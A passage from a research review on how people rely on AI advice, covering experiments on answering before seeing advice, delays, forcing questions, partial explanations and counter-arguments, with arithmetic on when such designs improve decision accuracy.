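In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Another 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person read 40 profiles based on real cases and estimated the risk from 0% to 100%. One group worked alone, and another saw a statistical model's risk score next to each profile. A third group made a prediction, saw the score and then predicted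 again.

Each prediction earned a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who predicts a 30% risk scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's score at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
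| People who answered first, before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people, after seeing the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered first ended up more accurate than people who saw the score at once, but only by about 0.01. Even before they saw the score for a case, they did much better than people working alone. Roughly 70% to 75% of their total improvement was already present in these first predictions. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's score after each prediction taught people to predict later cases better. Someone who makes a single decision wouldn't get that benefit.

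Participants could move partway toward the model's percentage, so this experiment has no rates of over-reliance or under-reliance. The nearest equivalent is whether people moved further toward the model's prediction when it was more accurate. People who answered first did not. This is a harsh test, because a sensible prediction of 30% looks inaccurate whenever the borrower happens to default. But people who answered first also judged the model's overall accuracy poorly, tending to rate it as more accurate when the predictions they had seen were worse.

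Answering first made people treat defendants of different races more evenly. People who saw the score at once departed from it in a way that raised the predicted risk of Black defendants by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points among people who answered first.

### Radiologists who commit to a reading

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates and flags from the start. The other eight read each image first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their readings.

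Radiologists who saw the AI at once marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who read first. The difference was clearest near the 60% threshold for flagging. Findings just above and just below it should look about equally suspicious, so a sudden jump there in the share marked as present suggests that the flag itself influenced people. The jump was 24 percentage points for the first group and 11 for the second. The second group hardly changed any readings after seeing the flags, so much of its jump presumably reflects real differences between the findings.

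Combined accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI at once and 90% for those who read first, against 94% for the AI alone. But about 93% of the findings were absent, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have scored about 93%. Comparing only the findings on which experts usually agree is more useful, because their reference answers are the most reliable. The rates below are calculated from the accuracies that Fogliato and colleagues report for those findings.

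| | Saw the AI at once | Read the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 38% | 34% |
| Under-reliance | 4% | 6% |
| Gap between right and wrong advice accepted | 58 points | 60 points |

Reading first apparently made radiologists accept less advice of both kinds. The gap between the two barely changed, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline of several points.

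The eight radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings (0.7%) after seeing the AI's answers, so the AI can't have altered their accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers counted as over-reliance in this group were presumably mistakes the radiologists had made before seeing the AI's answers.

Radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI's output seem to have taken disagreements with it less seriously than those who saw it at once, the opposite of what we would expect if a first answer helped people compare their own view with the AI's. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI at once. They also found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

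The AI influenced radiologists more when they saw its output at once, mainly on less urgent findings. Those who saw it at once marked 76% of the non-critical findings it flagged, while those who read the image first marked 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, but it fits the view that people check more carefully when more is at stake.

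### The first answer as an anchor

The radiologists who read first revised only about 5% of the readings that disagreed with the AI. But in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 34% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the radiologists were anchored on their own readings. Only 52% of the findings the AI flagged were present, so an expert had good reason not to add a finding just because the AI flagged it. Effort may also have mattered. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists disliked having to stop and reassess an image they had just finished.

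A strong anchoring effect isn't inevitable. Green and Chen's participants improved their predictions after seeing the model's score. They had one number to reconsider instead of 33 findings, and they could adjust it slightly without deciding that their first answer was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which lay people performed about equally well whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's prediction.

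The existing experiments change both whether people study the case before seeing the advice and whether they commit to an answer, so they can't separate the two effects. An experimenter could isolate the effect of commitment by giving everyone the same time to study a case before the advice appears but asking only half of them to record an answer. If the recorded answer is an anchor, that half should reject correct advice more often.

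With a chatbot, a person's first answer can also affect the advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of chatbot advice to clinicians, the chatbot was instructed to ask whether the clinician wanted to share an assessment before it analyzed the case. If the clinician declined, the chatbot produced its own list of possible diagnoses first. As the title indicates, clinicians' input can make the chatbot's recommendations better or worse. If a doctor shares a wrong diagnosis, the chatbot may repeat it, which looks like confirmation. Designers who want an independent second opinion should have people record their answers without giving the chatbot access to them.

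### Chatbot opinions and AI summaries

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Clinicians can evidently benefit from advice given after their own assessment, but this comparison doesn't show which order is better, or whether the order changed over-reliance, under-reliance or both.

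Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied how the order of information affects online shopping. Their 278 participants first rated four products from the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Both groups rated the products again after each step. The summaries and reviews each had positive and negative versions, so they sometimes contradicted each other.

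On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitude toward a product by about 0.89 points in the summary's direction when it came before the reviews and by 0.39 points when it came after them. These figures come from the published statistical model and apply to someone with an average earlier rating. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Everyone had recorded a rating before seeing the summary, so committing to an answer didn't prevent the AI from influencing them. Seeing the reviews first did reduce its influence. This suggests that answering first may do little for people who have hardly any evidence to base an answer on. A product description gives people much less to work with than an X-ray gives a radiologist.

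People also underestimated the AI's influence. The AI summary shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. These ratings had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little, or whether either order led to better decisions.

### Waiting for the advice

The main evidence for delay alone comes from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. In online and in-person experiments, people made simple visual judgments with help from algorithms that responded at different speeds. People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithms responded more slowly, as we would expect if they were judging the advice better. Buçinca and colleagues cited this result as a reason for their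 30-second wait.

However, this result is about good and bad algorithms. People could follow a good algorithm more often without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong, so the result doesn't establish that over-reliance and under-reliance both decreased when people used a single imperfect system. In interviews, people often said they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, takes this as evidence of deliberate thinking. It is at least some evidence that not everyone merely sits through a delay.

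A delay may also change what people think of the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful after the two-second delay than after the longer ones, although the same model wrote them all. Many thought the chatbot was deliberating. The delay had no clear effect on how people used the chatbot. Because the tasks were open-ended, the study did not measure accuracy or wrong reliance.

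By contrast, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted algorithms less when they were slow. The two results may differ because people expect a chatbot to need time to write a thoughtful reply but expect a prediction almost at once. In both cases, the delay changes people's trust for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. A message such as "AI is processing the image" could therefore give people a chance to think but also make them trust the AI more. Designers could avoid this added trust by telling people that the pause is for their benefit.

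### More time with the advice on screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed people the AI's answer immediately and varied how long they had to consider it. The researchers reasoned that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, which takes time, so someone in a hurry may stop too soon.

In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. They practiced on 15 students, learned the correct answer each time, and heard that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and couldn't move on early. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that people might spot.

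Over-reliance on the eight reversed predictions was 52% when people had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, the AI was right three times out of four, and people rejected its prediction about 10% of the time however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped them reject wrong advice without making them reject more advice in general. This is the most direct evidence that a change in timing can help people tell good advice from bad.

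The size of the benefit from the extra 15 seconds is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. The results don't include separate figures for under-reliance or combined accuracy. Ten seconds was also close to the minimum the task required, so the results may show the harm of rushing people more than the benefit of making them wait.

A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. The AI was right on 60% of cases, and people working alone did about as well. Some participants had 17.5 seconds for every case. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another group had the same varying times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

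| | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong and unsure | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 38% | 61.9% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds | 64% | 61.5% |
| AI, 25 or 10 seconds | 63% | 61.0% |
| AI, 25 or 10 seconds, with its confidence | 56% | 61.9% |

Giving people an extra 7.5 seconds barely changed over-reliance on these cases, while telling people the AI was unsure lowered it by about 6 points. Rastogi and colleagues didn't test the confidence label without also varying how long people had, so the label may help only when people have enough time to act on it.

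People who had varying times and saw no label agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who always had 17.5 seconds. If time were all that mattered, the varying-time group should have agreed more often, because they had less time for these cases. Their under-reliance on confident predictions was 14%. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that giving people more time only when the AI was unsure made it seem less reliable than it was.

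### Less weight or better judgment

Answering first seems mainly to reduce the weight people give to advice, and whether that helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Among Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, those who read first accepted 2 percentage points less right advice and 4 points less wrong advice. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, that trade improves combined accuracy only when

4 × (1 − *a*) > 2 × *a*

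or when the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right in 94% of cases, the same changes would cost about 1.6 correct readings per 100. The exact threshold is uncertain because the two differences are small and could be due to chance.

The evidence that extra time improves judgment is somewhat better, at least for people who were rushed and knew enough to find the error. But in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, people with extra time rejected clearly more wrong advice only when they also learned that the AI was unsure.

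## Making people examine the advice: questions, reflection and partial explanations

Requiring people to answer first or wait controls when they see AI advice but leaves them to decide what to think about. Other designs direct their attention to the content of the advice, for example by having them answer a question about how the AI reached its answer, review the case point by point, work out something the explanation leaves out, or read an argument against the advice. People can complete any of these tasks without doing the thinking the designers intended.

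| Design | Thinking it is meant to produce | How someone can comply without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the advice | Looking for a weak point in the AI's reasoning | Pick any option and move on |
| Guided reflection | Weighing the evidence for and against an answer | List reasons for the answer already chosen |
| Partial explanation | Working out the missing part | Accept the answer and ignore the gap |
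| Argument against the advice | Comparing two cases on their merits | Dismiss the argument, or give in to it, unread |

Prompts that people can skip are weaker still. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), nine people carried out tasks with instructions from an augmented-reality system, then repeated the tasks with added prompts to reflect. Six often ignored the prompts to assess themselves or review their progress because they couldn't tell what those prompts were for.

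### Leaving out part of the explanation

Designers leave gaps in explanations on the theory that people given a complete explanation have no reason to work anything out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly claims that if the AI withholds its recommendation and gives only information relevant to the decision, people have to consider and weigh the options.

Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected written text. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still.

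That order doesn't fit the theory well. If people caught errors mainly because information was held back, a partial explanation should have beaten a complete one. The results fit better with the view, suggested by the maze experiments, that explanations help when they make checking easier.

Leaving a gap in an explanation can make an error harder to catch, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI gives 12 units as the length of the shortest path through a graph, but its path consists of lines 4, 5 and 6 units long. Someone who sees the whole path can add up the lengths, get 15 and reject the answer. If the AI shows only the first two lines, the person has to find the third to catch the same error. That takes more work, and someone who doesn't do it won't see that the lengths contradict the answer.

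People given partial explanations may still have thought harder than people given complete ones, but the missing information may have hurt them more than the extra thinking helped. An experiment could test this by eventually showing everyone the complete explanation, but asking half of them to fill in a missing part first. If filling in the part helps, that half should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

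The case for withholding the AI's answer is stronger when the goal is teaching. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and coworkers on beginners learning to program with AI. The most effective technique had learners reason through the code's structure step by step before they saw the AI's version. But people can learn more from an AI and still follow more of its mistakes, as some did in Buçinca and colleagues' 2024 exercise experiment.

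### Questions about an AI's plan

A chatbot's output is often much longer than a path or a diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing questions on AI-written plans, which list the steps an AI will follow before it produces a draft.

Their 214 participants all reviewed the same five plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps.

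Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then did one of the following:

- 45 people answered questions about assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- 50 people answered "what if" questions. They named the most critical step and considered how the outcome would change if it failed or were different.
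- 59 people answered both kinds of question.
- 60 people just clicked a "Proceed" button.

Afterward, everyone rated readiness again and wrote feedback on the plan and draft, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers used this feedback to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

The questions had no right or wrong answers, and people in the assumptions group could move on after working through one step. On average, they worked through more than one, so at least some of them weren't just trying to finish as quickly as possible.

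People who answered questions about assumptions over-relied least, and people who answered "what if" questions over-relied most (*p* = 0.008). The published effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. The experiment is therefore evidence that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, but not that either works better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance.

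Even the difference between the two kinds of question is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. The test treated 285 judgments as independent, but they came from 95 people who made three each. Someone who reads carelessly will probably miss more than one error, so the data contain less information than 285 independent judgments would.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that "what if" questions did worse because imagining how a change would affect a whole plan is hard work. The questions may also have done worse because they concern how much a step matters, not whether it is correct. A person can explain in detail what would happen if the AI did not group the product reviews by theme, and never consider whether it is grouping them sensibly.

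In separate interviews, 12 people worked with each kind of question and with none. One skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. Others read parts of the plan they had skipped, or returned to source documents they had barely looked at. The questions could get people to look at more of the material, which is necessary for finding errors.

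People's ratings of the questions were a poor guide to how well the questions reduced over-reliance. Those who answered both kinds rated them more helpful than people who answered only one kind, but their over-reliance wasn't reliably lower.

### Conflicting figures on accuracy

A second analysis in the same paper seems to contradict its main conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model of accuracy, meaning how often people correctly recognized whether a plan contained an error, and adjusted for differences between tasks and for participants' traits and experience with AI. In this model, people who answered questions about assumptions had 0.45 times the odds of being accurate of people who answered none (95% interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this means the questions made people considerably worse at judging the plans.

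Yet the assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the unadjusted results, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. They interpret the model as evidence that the questions made people less likely to be wrong.

The most likely explanation is that the model counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. If so, subtracting each published figure from 100% gives the actual accuracy.

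| Group | Adjusted accuracy as published | Accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds of question | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" questions | 58% | 42% |

The order in the last column matches the order in the unadjusted data. The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. In the unadjusted data, people were less accurate on the three plans with errors than on the two without, but the model estimates that they were more accurate on the plans with errors. Adjusting for participants' traits shouldn't reverse that difference, because every participant did all five tasks.

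If the coding is reversed, questions about assumptions multiplied the odds of an accurate judgment by about 2.2, which would be the paper's best evidence that they work better than no questions. But that result is also doubtful, because the model gives *p* = 0.002 for the difference between these two groups, while a comparison corrected for multiple testing gives *p* = 0.33. With four groups, the correction should have raised the value to only about 0.01. Until someone reanalyzes the data, it is safer to rely on the unadjusted comparison, in which the assumptions group did better than the "what if" group and neither clearly differed from the group with no questions.

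### Explanations posed as questions

Questions can also carry information. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned an AI's explanations into questions. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. In an invented example, someone claims that vitamins cure the flu because a neighbor took them and recovered. An ordinary explanation would be that one recovery doesn't prove a cure. The question version would be "If one person took vitamins and recovered, does it follow that vitamins cure the flu?"

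People who received questions spotted flawed statements better than people who received explanations or no feedback. The questions required people to draw the conclusion themselves, in line with the theory of cognitive forcing. But each question also drew attention to the exact place where the argument failed.

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. A mistaken AI would ask about the wrong part of an argument. Its question might then mislead people as an ordinary explanation does, perhaps more so, because people who reach a conclusion themselves may feel surer of it.

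Questions did less well in a harder task. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 108 people made decisions about managing diabetes with various kinds of AI support. Questions from the AI encouraged people to reflect but often made their performance worse. The extra effort may have distracted them from the decision, or they may not have known enough about diabetes to benefit from the questions.

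*Thinking Assistants* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that questions prompt reflection best when they come with expert knowledge. It compares chatbots that ask questions, give advice or do both in conversations about personal choices, such as whether to put career success ahead of free time. The hypothesis is plausible, since a question about something unfamiliar is hard to answer without more information. But these choices have no agreed right answer, so the comparison can't show whether combining questions with expert knowledge helps people reject wrong advice.

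Long written answers create another difficulty because people can combine the AI's text with their own instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write answers based on documents with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. Forcing functions did not always prevent the made-up material from lowering the quality of people's answers. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. Someone who does this has worked out the right answer but still passes on the AI's error.

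### Arguments against the advice

The software can suggest a weakness in the advice instead of asking people to find one. When someone's trust in the AI was high, Srinivasan and Thomason's software showed a counter-explanation, which argued against the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance, while supporting explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low. Choosing the explanation according to trust in this way improved results both for lay people answering science questions and for doctors making diagnoses.

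A counter-explanation gives people specific content to examine, but the software shows it based on how much the person trusts the AI, not on whether the advice is wrong. Someone with high trust in an AI that is usually right will mostly see arguments against correct answers. The design therefore depends on people being able to tell good counterarguments from bad ones. If they can't, it will mainly make them accept less advice, whether correct or incorrect.

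Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a design with no argument. When trust was high, people saw the AI's answer, read a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before deciding. This also reduced over-reliance, so a prompt doesn't always need to identify a possible error. However, these participants had already given their own answer, so they knew what the alternative was and where they disagreed with the AI. A request to think carefully may help less when someone has only the AI's answer.

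The software can also look for weaknesses in the person's reasoning. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people predicted house prices and gave their reasons. An AI examined how its own estimate would change if the facts were different, and used this to point out possible flaws in their arguments. People over-relied on the AI less than with ordinary AI recommendations, but it took more mental effort. This method suits the person's mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a renovated kitchen, but is less obviously suited to the AI's, since the same model supplies both the estimate and the criticism.

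Getting people to doubt an AI may not change what they do. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", short texts that criticize an AI's suggestions and propose alternatives, with 24 people who used AI to draw up shortlists. Those who saw provocations were more likely to report having considered that the AI could be wrong. But they performed 155 actions in the software and those who saw none performed 152, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting actions is a crude way to detect thinking, because someone can reconsider a shortlist without clicking anything. The self-reports can exaggerate how much people thought, since those who have just read a criticism of the AI will naturally say that they considered its faults.

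### Finding the error and recognizing it

To correct wrong advice, a person has to look at the part that is wrong and then recognize the error. Prompts mostly affect the first of these, and knowledge affects the second. In a rough model,

errors caught = errors in the advice × chance of examining the faulty part × chance of recognizing the error.

The number of errors people catch can depend heavily on where a prompt directs them. Apart from the warm-up task, each of Ghosh and colleagues' plans had six steps. If one step is faulty, someone who examines one step at random has a one in six chance of choosing it, and someone who examines three has a one in two chance. If people who examine the faulty step recognize the problem 60% of the time, the first person will catch 10% of such errors and the second 30%. A question attached to the faulty step would raise that to 60%.

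A question about a particular step can't lead people directly to a step that is missing. To catch an omission, they have to compare the plan with what the task requires. We therefore expect questions about assumptions to work better for wrong steps than for missing ones. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment can't test this because they didn't set out to compare types of error, and each type appeared in only one task.

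Software that lists an AI's assumptions makes it easier for people to find what they need to check. *AI Watchdog* describes a data-analysis tool that divides a task into subgoals and assumptions that people can edit. The tool helped people check and steer the AI's work. Its users can spend their effort judging an assumption, whereas participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment spent some of their effort working out what the AI had assumed.

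Designers seldom know where an AI's errors will be. If software could reliably identify the faulty step, it could correct it without questioning the user. Designers can still use weaker clues, such as a step where the AI's confidence is low or a claim without a source. Prompts based on these clues will sometimes draw attention to a sound step, so people also need to be able to leave correct work alone.

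People who know enough can sometimes find the faulty part without being shown it. The reflection step in Ren's experiment was general, but it still helped students reject ChatGPT's wrong advice. Students who had to reflect changed their answers toward the AI's on 46.8% of trials, compared with 58.6% among those who used ChatGPT freely. The difference was largest when the advice was wrong, and both groups often ended up agreeing with correct advice.

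More thought can't supply knowledge that people lack, as the trials in medicine suggested. Pointing out a doubtful claim may still help someone with a little knowledge, because judging one claim is easier than searching a whole answer for it. But someone who knows nothing about diabetes won't benefit much from being told that a dose looks doubtful unless the prompt also gives the normal dose. A prompt that does this supplies information as well as forcing thought, so any improvement could come from the information.

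Willingness to think may matter too. Communications of the ACM describes research at Beijing Normal University on how 1,000 students used ChatGPT. Students' general willingness to think mattered more than their desire to find out whether particular claims were accurate. As described, the research did not test a forcing function, so it can't show whether a prompt would make up for a lack of willingness.

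That willingness could also wear off. Researchers have mostly tested reflection and forcing designs in single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. People may reread a plan the first time a question prompts them to, but click through without thinking by the fiftieth. Prompts that appear only where there is reason for doubt might hold people's attention longer, because answering them would more often reveal an error.

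An experiment could separate the effect of pointing people to an error from the effect of knowing enough to recognize it. Researchers would first test whether each participant can recognize certain errors when shown them in isolation. Participants would then review AI advice containing those errors, with a prompt about the faulty part, a prompt about a sound part, or no prompt. If prompts work by pointing to the error, the prompt about the faulty part should help only people who passed the initial test, and the prompt about a sound part should help nobody. If any interruption is enough to make people think, both prompts should help the people who passed. Including advice without errors would show whether prompts also make people reject correct answers.

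## When forcing improves decisions, and at what cost

Researchers usually call a forcing function successful if it reduces over-reliance. The argument that it therefore improves decisions is short:

1. Forcing makes people accept less wrong advice.
2. Accepting wrong advice leads to wrong decisions.
3. So forcing makes people's decisions better.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because neither covers cases in which the AI is right. The argument also needs the premise that forcing adds more correct decisions when the AI is wrong than it removes when the AI is right. The relevant measure is the gain in correct answers, which may differ from the drop in over-reliance.

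### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Suppose forcing adds *g* to people's accuracy when the AI is wrong and takes away *l* when it is right. Then

change in combined accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

which is positive only if

*g* / *l* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

| AI's accuracy | *g* / *l* must exceed | Largest loss that a 20-point gain can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 points |
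| 75% | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2 points |

In the 2021 nutrition experiment, the estimated ratio for finding the ingredient was 3.8, just above the 3 needed when the AI is 75% accurate. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would have reduced their correct answers by almost four per 100.

If forcing does not lower people's accuracy when the AI is right, it helps however accurate the AI is, but the benefit shrinks as the AI's errors become rarer. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, forcing that raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the advice is wrong corrects one decision in 500.

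The condition is exact arithmetic, but *g* and *l* probably change with the AI's accuracy. People who almost never meet errors may stop looking for them even when prompted, which would lower *g*. They may also become less likely to reject good advice, which would lower *l*. Many of the experiments used an AI that was right about three quarters of the time, so they are a poor guide to *g* and *l* for a much more accurate AI.

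### When one mistake is worse than the other

The condition so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs *M* and rejecting a right one costs *R*, forcing is worthwhile when

*g* / *l* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*R* / *M*).

Suppose an AI routes 1,000 customer emails to departments and gets 950 right. A forcing step raises people's accuracy by 20 points on the 50 errors and lowers it by 2 points on the other 950. People then correct 10 more of the AI's errors but change 19 more of its right answers to wrong ones. All misrouted emails are equally annoying, so the forcing step does more harm than good.

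Suppose the 1,000 cases are scans that the AI labeled clear, and 50 of them show a tumor. Rejecting a correct "clear" leads to an unnecessary follow-up test, while accepting a wrong one means missing a tumor. If a missed tumor is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, catching 10 tumors is worth 200 unnecessary tests, and the forcing step causes 19. The required ratio falls from 19 to 0.95, and the actual ratio is 10.

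When the AI reports a tumor, the more harmful error is rejecting a correct report, which means missing a tumor. Accepting a wrong report leads to an unnecessary test. With the same accuracy and costs, the ratio would have to exceed 380. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missed tumors should therefore consider a forcing step for "clear" results and leave it out when the AI reports a tumor.

### When the AI is better than its users

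AI systems now outperform many of the people they might advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions and orders tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports its results on 304 difficult published cases and 325 emergency cases, alongside those of generalist doctors who could consult reference works. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that doctors without reference works scored 22% on the difficult cases.

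These figures compare the AI with doctors working without it. The last two rows of the table are estimates of what might happen if the doctors had the final say, assuming that doctors are as likely to be right on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others.

| | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Doctors alone | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| Most that doctors could add by correcting the AI | 6.1 points | 9.2 points |
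| Loss if doctors replaced a random tenth of its answers with their own | 4.7 points | 3.4 points |

To add 6.1 points, doctors would have to overrule the AI whenever they were right and it was wrong, and never otherwise. No forcing function has come close. The true maximum gain may be lower, because cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for doctors too. But it could be higher in a real clinic, where doctors can notice things about a patient that simulated cases leave out.

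Comparisons across many experiments also suggest that people find it hard to improve on an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. (Taking the higher of two measured averages as the baseline makes the combination look slightly worse than it is when the two are close.)

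Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better alone, but adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, forcing should work best for people who are at least as good as the AI, since they have the knowledge to use the extra thought well.

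Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People using AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the human checks of the agents' work were small.

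Neither analysis isolates forcing, so neither shows that it fails when the AI is better. They do suggest dividing the work as an alternative. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the work avoids asking a weaker judge to review every answer from a stronger one. Where the law requires a person to make the whole decision, the work can't be divided this way, and the relevant comparison is with that person working alone.

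### Time, dislike and abandonment

Even a forcing step that improves accuracy may not be worth the time it takes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people play doctors to sick aliens for 20 minutes, using a set of logical rules to choose each alien's medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that earned half credit 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Over-reliance here means following a second-best or wrong recommendation. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. Some worked against a countdown.

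The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | Over-reliance | Score | Time per alien | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, advice at once | 41% | 77% | 76 seconds | 12 |
| No countdown, answer first | 36% | 79% | 79 seconds | 12 |
| Countdown, advice at once | 59% | 74% | 41 seconds | 22 |
| Countdown, answer first | 44% | 76% | 55 seconds | 17 |

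With the countdown, answering first lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points, but the 2-point difference in score could be due to chance. If the difference is real, people took an extra 14 seconds on each alien to gain two points per 100 aliens, or about 12 minutes per point. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a product review. In a crowded emergency room, the extra time could also make some patients wait much longer.

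Answering first may have a larger effect than the puzzle results suggest. Swaroop and colleagues point out that nobody could solve the puzzles at a glance, so participants may already have been thinking analytically.

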